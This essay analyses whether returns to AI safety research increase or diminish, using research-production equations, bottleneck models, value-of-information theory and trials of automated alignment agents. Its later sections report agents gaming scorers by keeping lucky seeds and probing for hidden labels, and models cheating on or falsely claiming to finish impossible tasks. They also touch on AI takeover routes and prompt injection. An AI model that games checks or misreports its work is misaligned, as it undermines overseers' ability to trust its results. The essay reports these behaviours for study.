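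### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation associated with Charles Jones:

growth of knowledge = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 1/2, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them do the same work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries help with later ones and negative if they have used up the easy ones.

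The two exponents combine into a single returns exponent. If effort is constant for T years, φ is below 1 and the field starts from almost nothing, the equation gives

A is proportional to (R^λ × T)^(1/(1 − φ))

so the returns exponent for effort is λ/(1 − φ). With λ = 1/2 and φ = 0 it is 1/2, and with φ = −1 it falls to 1/4. With λ = 3/4 and φ = 1/2 it is 1.5, so returns increase in spite of the duplication. Diminishing returns require λ + φ to be less than 1, and evidence of duplication alone cannot establish that.

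Duplicated work is one reason to expect diminishing returns. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory can make twice as many goods if it doubles all its inputs, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. He thinks the standard equation is too optimistic because it allows unlimited progress in any period, given enough researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, for example. He proposes that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs instantly. But copies of one model also have similar biases, so they may tend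 to make the same mistakes.

The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Across computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual firms, research effort rose nearly everywhere and research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor.

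Whether chip research has diminishing returns depends on the unit of progress. Over four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times. A power law that fits those two figures has a returns exponent of nearly 5, far above 1, so returns increase steeply if the unit is one transistor. They diminish if the unit is one doubling of density. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised a similar objection to the working paper, questioning why the specification Bloom and colleagues chose should be the benchmark. Their choice makes sense for explaining economic growth, which economists measure in percentages, but it would show falling productivity even in a field where every researcher added the same absolute amount forever.

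For safety, the nearest counterpart to doubling chip density is probably halving the hazard. If the chip figures carried over, doubling research effort would halve the hazard almost five times. At a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, returns measured by the probability of survival would then increase at first, because that requires only about 2.6 halvings per doubling of effort. So the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with increasing returns to safety research, for someone who thinks the risk is high.

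The chip figures may also not apply to safety research at all. Chip designers had a precise target and could tell every year whether they had met it. No one has a series of hazard measurements to compare with the number of safety researchers, so nobody can estimate λ and φ for safety in the same way. Trammell suggests an experiment for AI research in general, in which growing numbers of AI agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would help separate duplication from rising difficulty, which historical data mix together.

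### Bottlenecks between compute and people

Research needs several inputs at once, so if one is fixed, adding more of the others may achieve less and less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses how shortages of human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI agents and compute for training could each slow AI research.

A standard way to describe this is the constant-elasticity production function. For compute K and labour L, research output is

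F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce compute with more researchers, who might design or choose experiments better. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and output cannot rise above a fixed multiple of the scarcer input. The table below holds compute at 1 and gives the two inputs equal weights.

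| Labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output to 2. The three cases differ little over the first doubling of labour, so a laboratory that had made only small changes to its staffing would not know which case applied to it.

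The function is symmetrical, so the same thing happens when a laboratory adds compute without adding people. Suppose a laboratory raises safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third and hires no one. Starting from balanced inputs, research output rises by a factor of 2.8 if σ is 2, by a factor of 1.7 if σ is 0.5, and not at all if the inputs cannot replace each other. Doubling both inputs always doubles output, so the bottleneck argument supports diminishing returns to compute or researchers alone, but not to a budget that a laboratory can divide freely between them.

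Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 company-year observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise the ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

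They then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. In this version, the second input is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

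The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments grew larger. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore spending a growing share on experiments that were becoming more expensive relative to labour, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

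Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which put it just across the line between substitutes and complements. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, which seems to understate the change.

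These data all concern AI research in general, most of which is capability research. Safety research probably includes some work where clever design can make up for a shortage of chips and some where it can't. An interpretability researcher, for example, can learn a lot from a small model, but checking whether the newest model behaves differently when no one is watching requires running that model.

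Skilled judgment may be a tighter constraint than chips or staff numbers. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. A laboratory can buy chips faster than it can train people to have good research taste. Still, the constraint should loosen as AI agents take over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the production function above with σ = 0.5, reducing the weight of the fixed input from a half to a tenth raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 10.

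### Work that has to happen in sequence

Time is the one input a laboratory cannot buy. Nate Soares, who has long worked on alignment theory, gives an invented example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can do 900 of those years at the same time, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are split into four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, because each step depends on the one before.

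In this example, 40 researchers can finish everything in 25 years, and 4,000 would need just as long. If dangerous AI arrives in 20 years, no budget is large enough to finish in time. If it would arrive in 26, research that hastens its arrival by two years leaves too little time to finish, even if it also completes all 900 of the divisible person-years. Soares uses this to reject a common defence of safety work that also advances capabilities, which is that it helps safety more.

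Soares says the numbers are made up, so the argument depends on how much of alignment research is sequential. He expects theoretical work to be the most sequential, because a field may have to build on flawed concepts before anyone can see how to replace them. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models is easier to divide, since many people can make observations at once. Critics reply that mathematics and theory are unusual in this respect, and that engineering projects speed up greatly when a country assigns many more people to them in wartime. That is true, but wartime engineers generally knew what they were trying to build. People will expect several 25-year pieces of sequential work if they think the field still lacks its basic concepts, but few if they think current methods can make advanced AI safe with enough testing and refinement.

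Faster thinking could also shorten the sequence. An AI system that reasons many times faster than a person might do decades of theoretical work in a few years, if it is good enough at theory. Experiments are harder to speed up, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell observes that more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires a technological advance such as faster chips.

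## Reasons to expect increasing returns

Returns to safety research can increase when a piece of research is worth little until other work is in place. The usual arguments for diminishing returns assume that each piece does some good by itself, so returns depend on how soon the best pieces run out. Returns can also increase if safety research lets a laboratory trust AI agents with more of the later work.

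### Thresholds and the odds of survival

An AI system might be capable enough to take control from people and still have some motives to do so after researchers have removed most of them. If it acts on those that remain, people lose control just as they would have without the research. Safety would then have a threshold, and all the benefit of the research would come from the effort that crossed it.

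*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case about computer security. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, which has long been pessimistic about alignment. In the dialogue, an investor in a drone company hopes some security advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from zero to 10 percent. A security expert answers that a good adviser might quintuple the odds of success, but odds of a million to one against would only improve to 200,000 to one against, which is still practically zero. If a project started with a 15 percent chance, work on it might raise that to 30 or even 80 percent.

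In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring all progress on AI risk by the log-odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds is their logarithm. Each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, but how much it raises the chance of survival depends on the starting point.

| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
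| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

If every unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor, returns increase until the probability of survival reaches 50 percent and diminish after that. Yudkowsky thought the probability was close to zero, and at that level even a large improvement in the odds barely changes it.

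However, choosing log-odds as the unit doesn't establish that effort multiplies the odds in this way. Perhaps each doubling of effort is what multiplies them, so that the odds grow as effort to some power b. When effort grows by 1 percent, the marginal return then changes by about b − 1 − 2bp percent, so returns increase only while

p < (b − 1) / (2b)

For b = 2, returns increase only while the chance of survival is below 25 percent. For b = 1, where doubling the effort doubles the odds of survival, returns diminish from the start, however low the chance of survival. As with hazard, then, high risk alone does not show that returns are increasing.

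Uncertainty about where a threshold lies smooths the expected curve, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty. This is the standard reply to threshold arguments, but smoothing doesn't always remove the flat stretch. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100 units of effort, the first 50 units add nothing to the chance of crossing it, and each later unit adds two percentage points. So the argument for increasing returns depends on confidence that some minimum effort is necessary, which is a stronger claim than that a threshold exists.

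The system's power also matters. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes vulnerability to AI as a matter of degree, greater when AI systems have more ways to take over, when those ways are easier, and when fewer systems would have to cooperate. Imperfect scruples might be enough to rule out every route to power if a system has only a few difficult ones, but probably not if it has thousands of easy ones. The threshold argument is therefore most convincing for systems far more capable than people, and less convincing for the ones laboratories will build first.

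### Parts that must all work

The security expert in MIRI's dialogue argues that every exposed part of a secure system must be robust, because an attacker can exploit any weak one. AI safety may work the same way. Carlsmith lists three "security factors": the ability to make more capable systems safely, the ability to track and forecast their risks, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high. For example, an accurate warning achieves little if the company releases the system anyway.

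If three parts are independent and each works with probability p, all three work with probability p³. The table compares this with a case where any one of the three is enough.

| Chance that each part works | All three must work | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 78.4% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 99.2% |

When all three parts must work, raising each from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 5.6 percentage points to the chance of success, and raising each from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 29.6. When any one is enough, the first increase adds 29.6 points and the second adds 5.6. So the argument for increasing returns depends on success requiring several safety measures to work together. Laboratories often want several layers of protection that could each stop a disaster alone, which would favor diminishing returns. Carlsmith's factors seem to be partly of each kind, because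 a company that can hold back for longer can also manage with slower safety research.

Researchers can avoid a flat stretch at the start of the curve by working on the weakest part first, unless all the parts are equally weak. Suppose three parts have chances of success of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Adding 0.1 to the weakest raises the chance that all three succeed by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for either of the others. The next 0.1 on the weakest part adds another 6.4, so the curve rises in a straight line from the start. If all three chances are 0.2, adding 0.1 to any one of them adds only 0.4 points.

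Overall returns can increase even when each part has diminishing returns. Suppose each of the three parts has a chance of working that grows with the square root of the effort put into it. Four times the effort then doubles all three chances, as long as they are still small, and makes joint success eight times as likely, which is a returns exponent of 1.5. If each chance grows with the fourth root, the exponent is 0.75 and returns diminish. In general, the exponents of the parts add up, and returns increase at first if the sum is above 1.

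### Evidence that changes a decision

Much safety research measures danger without reducing it. An evaluation that finds deception in a model helps only if someone acts differently, for instance by delaying the model's release. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has no value at the margin.

Suppose a laboratory must either release a model or delay it. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −90, and delay is worth 0. The laboratory should release if the chance of danger is below 10 percent. It believes the chance is 5 percent, so it would release. Before deciding, it can run a test that is equally likely to be right whether the model is safe or dangerous.

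| Accuracy of the test | Chance of danger after a warning | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0 |
| 60% | 7% | 0 |
| 70% | 11% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.5 |

A test with 60 percent accuracy is worthless, because the laboratory should release the model even after a warning. The test becomes useful at about 68 percent accuracy, and each further 10 points add 1.4 to its value. If the laboratory has more options, such as a limited release, the value curve can turn upwards more than once. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds that these upturns can occur at each point where more information changes the chosen action.

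Radner and Stiglitz's result also covers decisions that change gradually, such as how many months to delay. A little evidence slightly changes the laboratory's belief, and therefore the best delay. But the laboratory had already chosen the best delay given what it knew, and small adjustments near the best choice hardly matter. If the evidence is half as strong, the gain is a quarter as large. The marginal value of information therefore starts at zero, so if information is ever useful, its value must show increasing returns somewhere.

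*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) gives several conditions under which this fails. The laboratory might start out undecided. If it put the chance of danger at exactly 10 percent, release and delay would be equally good, so any evidence would favor one over the other, and each 10 points of accuracy would be worth 1.8 from the start. Or the evidence might be conclusive when it comes. Suppose researchers have some chance of catching a dangerous model doing something that no safe model would do. At the original 5 percent chance of danger, the first percentage point of their chance of catching it is worth as much as any later one.

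Returns also depend on how the laboratory counts its effort. In a common statistical model with normally distributed errors, the strength of evidence grows with the square root of the number of observations. For a gradual decision, this cancels the slow start in returns, and even the first observation has value. For a choice between release and delay, the first observation can still be worth nothing. With independent tests of 60 percent accuracy, one warning doesn't justify a delay but two do, so in the example the first test adds nothing, the second adds 0.10 and the third adds 0.26.

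Changing the units in which information is measured does not always restore diminishing returns. Chade and Schlee show that it fails when the first bit of information has no marginal value but does have a marginal cost. They consider the conditions for Radner and Stiglitz's result strong, but they also think increasing returns over some range are hard to rule out in general. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition for that result that depends only on the information and not on the user's preferences.

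*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a more optimistic answer. It measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount. Under that assumption, the value of information never has increasing returns, and returns strictly diminish when only two actions are worth considering, such as release and delay. A one-in-ten chance of running a full test provides a tenth of the information and a tenth of the expected value, so the most useful information of that amount must be worth at least a tenth as much as the full test. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful information of each amount, small amounts are almost always worth nothing.

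So the argument applies best to evaluations that make everyone slightly more or less worried, and least to searches that might turn up proof. It also applies less when the laboratory is already close to changing its mind.

### Fixed costs

A new research programme has to hire people, write software for running experiments and get access to suitable models before it has any results. Suppose this set-up takes F units of effort, and safety then grows with the square root of the rest:

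safety = √(E − F), for total effort E above F

Effort produces no progress until it reaches F, the amount needed for set-up. Beyond that point the marginal return falls, but the average return keeps rising until effort reaches 2F. If set-up takes 10 units, the average return is 0.12 at 12 units of effort, 0.16 at 20 and 0.14 at 40. A funder who looked only at averages between 12 and 20 units would conclude that returns were increasing, although each unit had added less than the one before.

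Some set-up costs are shared. Once one group has published a good tool for studying what happens inside a model, others can use it without paying to develop it again. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that training AI systems to do alignment research may require examples of good work and experts who can judge it, and that a young field has few of either. Collecting such examples would be expensive, but every copy of the resulting AI researcher could benefit.

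But a laboratory pays a fixed cost only once. Anthropic's safety teams already exist, so extra compute for their work doesn't have to cover setting them up. Fixed costs are a better argument for increasing returns when a government is founding an institute, or when researchers start on a direction that nobody has tried. They are also a reason not to spread a small budget across too many programmes. If setting up a programme takes 4 units of effort, a budget of 50 units leaves 10 for research when split among ten programmes and 42 when split between two.

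### AI agents that make later research easier

When AI agents do the research, compute provides labour as well as experiments. This eases the shortage of researchers but doesn't by itself make returns increase, since doubling both the agents and the experiments doubles the output at best.

Some methods turn compute into safety without much further research. *The Sweet Lesson* lists several, including debates between AI assistants, which become more reliable the longer they run, and argues that safety methods should generally improve with compute. That is useful, but it doesn't establish whether returns increase or diminish. If a method keeps getting closer to the correct answer, its accuracy must eventually level off.

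For returns to increase, research has to make later research more productive. Carlsmith describes an "AI safety feedback loop" in which safe AI systems help with safety research, and the results make it possible to use more capable systems safely. The research equation from the previous section can represent this. Let A be safety knowledge and C safety compute, and suppose that the amount of useful research labour the laboratory can safely get from its agents is C × A^β. The exponent β (beta) measures how much further the laboratory can trust its agents as safety knowledge grows. Then

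growth of safety knowledge = θ × C^λ × A^(φ + λβ)

As before, λ measures duplication and φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. With compute held fixed, progress per month increases if φ + λβ is above 0. If the sum is 1, knowledge grows exponentially, and if it is above 1, the percentage growth rate of knowledge also keeps rising.

The condition for increasing returns to compute is different. If φ + λβ is below 1 and the field starts from almost nothing, the returns exponent is λ/(1 − φ − λβ), which is above 1 when

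λ + φ + λβ > 1

The table assumes λ = 1/2 and φ = 0.

| β | Safety knowledge after time T, with fixed compute | Returns exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportional to T | 0.5 |
| 1 | Proportional to T² | 1 |
| 1.5 | Proportional to T⁴ | 2 |
| 2 | Grows exponentially | No single value |

With β = 1, progress accelerates over time, but doubling the compute only doubles the knowledge. So even if safety research is speeding up, we can't conclude that a larger budget would bring increasing returns.

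Nobody has measured β, and it may be zero for long periods. More safety knowledge gives a laboratory more useful labour only if distrust is what limits its use of agents. If the agents are not good enough at research, learning how to trust stronger ones won't help until someone builds them. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that if people hold back AI capabilities, the safety feedback loop will stall to a corresponding extent.

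A shift in the response curve is easy to mistake for increasing returns. Suppose a laboratory quadruples its safety compute over two years while better models triple the productivity of its safety research. On a square-root curve, the extra compute doubles research output, and the better models triple it again, for a sixfold increase in total. Crediting the whole increase to compute would give a returns exponent of about 1.3, when the true one is 0.5. The better models came mainly from capability research, and the laboratory would have had them even without increasing its safety budget. The increase is evidence of increasing returns only to the extent that the extra safety spending made later safety research more productive. To test for this, a laboratory would have to compare teams that start with the same models but have different safety budgets, and follow them long enough for any feedback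 to appear.

### Faster capability research and the cost of checking

The same agents can also speed up capability research. Suppose they make safety research three times as fast and capability research ten times as fast. AI would then reach a dangerous level in a tenth of the time, and researchers would by then have only 30 percent of the safety knowledge they would have gained without the agents. If both became ten times as fast, the amount of safety knowledge at that point would be unchanged. Speeding up safety research therefore reduces risk only if capability research speeds up less, or if laboratories hold capabilities back.

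Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help enormously with safety but cannot yet take over, given the precautions against them. He accepts that there may be no such period, or that AI progress may pass through it too quickly. Even during it, researchers may fail to get useful work out of the systems.

Capability research may also be easier to automate because, as Chan and colleagues suggested, safety is harder to measure. Carlsmith notes that in much of capability research, researchers only have to check whether a number went up. He compares much of alignment research to ordinary science, where experiments can expose mistakes, and some of it to philosophy, where people rely mostly on their own judgment. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. One commenter on *Can we safely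 automate alignment research?* doubts that effort can close the gap entirely, because revenue or chip production can show whether capability research has worked, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies will also face evaluation problems in capability research and will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. That may be true, but the solutions could come too late for safety.

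*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. As evidence that current models misreport their work, the paper cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 percent of samples.

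The need for human review can cancel the benefit of cheap AI labour. If reviewing one result takes 10 hours and a laboratory has 1,000 hours of expert time a month, it can check only 100 results a month, however many its agents produce. It can check many more when the tests are automatic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents worked on known faults such as sycophancy, and their remedies were tested on benchmarks fixed in advance, although the agents still cheated in 2.4 percent of cases. AI reviewers could increase the number of results checked for other problems, but the laboratory would need to know how far to trust them.

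Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors of AI researchers to be more correlated than those of people, because the agents share weights, training data and methods. If n studies have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of them is r, averaging the studies is only as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten studies are worth 3.6 independent studies and a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than 5. Extra compute spent on more studies of the same kind would then have steeply diminishing returns. If the laboratory treated the hundred studies as independent, the return could even be negative, because it would be far too confident in the result and might deploy a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back.

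## Estimating the curve from experiments

To estimate a response curve, researchers have to do the same safety research at several budgets and compare the results. Most experiments with AI agents have used a single budget, which gives only one point on the curve, not enough to determine its shape.

### Designing the experiment

The first step is to choose a safety outcome and a held-out test of it, one that nobody can use while developing a method. Agents can get very good at a test they can see without making the model any safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. They optimised a method against one benchmark and closed 71 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The same method closed only 2 percent of the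 gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it widened the gap by 12 percent. A curve based on the first benchmark would have greatly overstated the returns to this research.

The researchers then test three or more budgets that span at least a factor of ten, using the same AI models for each. Ideally, each budget has its own runs. Recording the results of one long run at several times takes much less compute, but an agent with a week may spend its first day differently from an agent with only a day. The best result so far also can't fall, so a single run always seems to be improving or holding steady.

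Finally, they fit several forms to the results, where E is the budget:

- logarithmic: safety = a + b × ln E
- power law: safety = a × E^b
- saturating: safety = M × E / (E + K)

In the power law, b is the returns exponent. In the saturating form, M is the ceiling and K is the budget needed to reach half of M. The table shows how similar the three forms can look within the range of an experiment.

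| Form | E = 1 | E = 3 | E = 10 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with b = 0.3 | 10 | 13.9 | 20 | 40 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 14.8 | 20 | 30 |
| Saturating with M = 22.5 | 10 | 15.9 | 20 | 22.2 |

An experiment with budgets of 1, 3 and 10 could distinguish these curves only at the budget of 3, where they differ by at most 2 points. A 200-question test has a standard error of about 2.5 points at such scores, so one run per budget would not be enough to tell them apart. Yet at a budget of 100, the power law predicts nearly twice as much safety as the saturating curve.

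An estimate of the returns exponent means little without its uncertainty. Suppose that repeated runs at the same budget typically differ from their average by 20 percent. One run at each of the budgets 1, 3 and 10 then estimates the exponent to within about ±0.24 at 95 percent confidence. If the true exponent is 0.3, that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a nearly flat curve from square-root growth. Four runs at each budget narrow the interval to ±0.12, and so does one run at each of 1, 10 and 100.

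A budget for automated research can also grow through more agents or more hours per agent. Varying the two separately gives an estimate of λ, the measure of duplicated work, because in the research equation associated with Charles Jones, λ equals the exponent for agents divided by the exponent for hours. If doubling the hours raised the result by 40 percent and doubling the agents raised it by 19 percent, the exponents would be about 1/2 and 1/4, and λ would be 1/2. The experiments below do not include this comparison.

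### Nine agents on one problem

The best-known result in automated safety research comes from Anthropic's April 2026 trial. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the problem they gave the agents, which was to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

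(score of the method − score of the weak teacher) / (score with correct answers − score of the weak teacher)

The performance gap recovered is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared findings and code, recovered 97 percent in five days. They used about 800 hours in total, and the compute and model use cost about $18,000.

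That is a large improvement, but it doesn't give a returns exponent. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $17,000. So the trial compared people and agents at roughly the same cost, leaving aside the compute the people used. It measured the distance between their response curves rather than the slope of either.

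The agents' best score kept rising late in the run, after their methods had stopped becoming more complex. How the researchers organised the agents also mattered. The nine successful agents each started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Nine others had no assigned directions and quickly settled on similar ideas. They recovered under 70 percent of the gap, almost three times as much as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). This suggests that duplicated work can reduce progress, and that some of this loss is avoidable without a larger budget.

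The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 percent on code. The second recovered 75 percent on mathematics and made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the original gap, so the best method may not have been tested on the production system. They suspect that they didn't get a good enough signal from the production model, and they had tried only one simple way to get it.

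The agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, and some exploited this. They retrained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest, or changed one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected. Such hacks distort an estimated curve because a larger budget allows more submissions, so the inflated part of the score grows with the budget and the slope comes out too steep. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research.

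### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring a curve. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each team had up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

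All ten teams made progress, and their top-scoring methods all beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Methods that the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Progress ranged from 26 percent of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 82 percent for deception. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

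On average across the ten runs, the agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. If the curve is a power law, this implies a returns exponent of about 0.16, so doubling the number of methods tried raises the best score by about 12 percent. Those returns would be steeply diminishing, but the exponent depends on when a run ends. If scores have already levelled off, extending the run puts a larger share of the final score in the first quarter, which lowers the estimated exponent.

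In two longer runs, twelve agents with eight chips each spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a larger open model. One team worked on a model with 32 billion parameters and the other on one with 72 billion. A score of 20 means, for example, that all ten behaviours improved by about a fifth of what was possible.

| Time | Best score, 32-billion model | Best score, 72-billion model |
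|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The results for the smaller model are close to logarithmic. Each doubling of time added about 1.7 points during the first day and about 1.6 over the rest of the week. A power law through the first and last scores has an exponent of about 0.15. For the larger model, the exponent was about 0.6 between two hours and three days, and then progress stopped. Each doubling of time added more after the first day than during it, which would look like acceleration on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, even though points per hour fell by about half.

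The same kind of agents, with the same budget and type of test, produced returns exponents of 0.15 on one model and 0.6 on another. Some of the difference may be luck, since there was only one run on each model. The difference is still a good reason not to apply an exponent from one experiment to safety research in general.

The plateau on the larger model is also hard to interpret. The agents submitted 112 more methods after the winning one, about half of the total, and none did better. If the agents had been drawing methods at random from a fixed distribution, as in Kortum's model of research as a search, the best one would have been equally likely to come at any point. A long plateau after a winner halfway through would then be unremarkable, so it doesn't show that no better method exists.

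The agents found methods with much higher scores, but the researchers rejected them for making the models refuse too many harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best rejected method scored 48, more than twice the winning method's score. A laboratory that tolerated more refusals would have measured a higher curve, perhaps with a different shape. Researchers therefore have to decide before they start which side effects they will accept, as well as which outcome they will measure.

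The measured returns also depend on which methods the agents are allowed to use. In an experiment on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary supervised training closed 4.5 percent of the gap, even though they could create any training data they liked and tried more methods than any other team. Adding one technique, which trains the model to stay close to an earlier copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7 percent, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4 percent. A new kind of method still helped a great deal when more search within the narrow set had almost stopped helping.

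Higher scores on the agents' benchmarks did not always mean safer behaviour in conversation. For two faults, the researchers took methods from different points in the ranking and had another AI model hold long, adversarial conversations with the resulting models. A judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
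|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top made little or no difference. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or small models with half an hour of training may be unable to get much safer. The study also suggests that returns could be logarithmic throughout and only look flat because the steps are small. Four methods for each fault are too few to decide between these explanations. If the pattern is real, returns measured by behaviour in conversation diminish faster than returns measured by benchmark score.

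The comparison with human researchers in the same study is weaker evidence about returns. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and they submitted only about four for each fault, against about 150 from the agents. With that many more ideas, the agents would win easily even if their typical idea was no better. If both sets came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about one.

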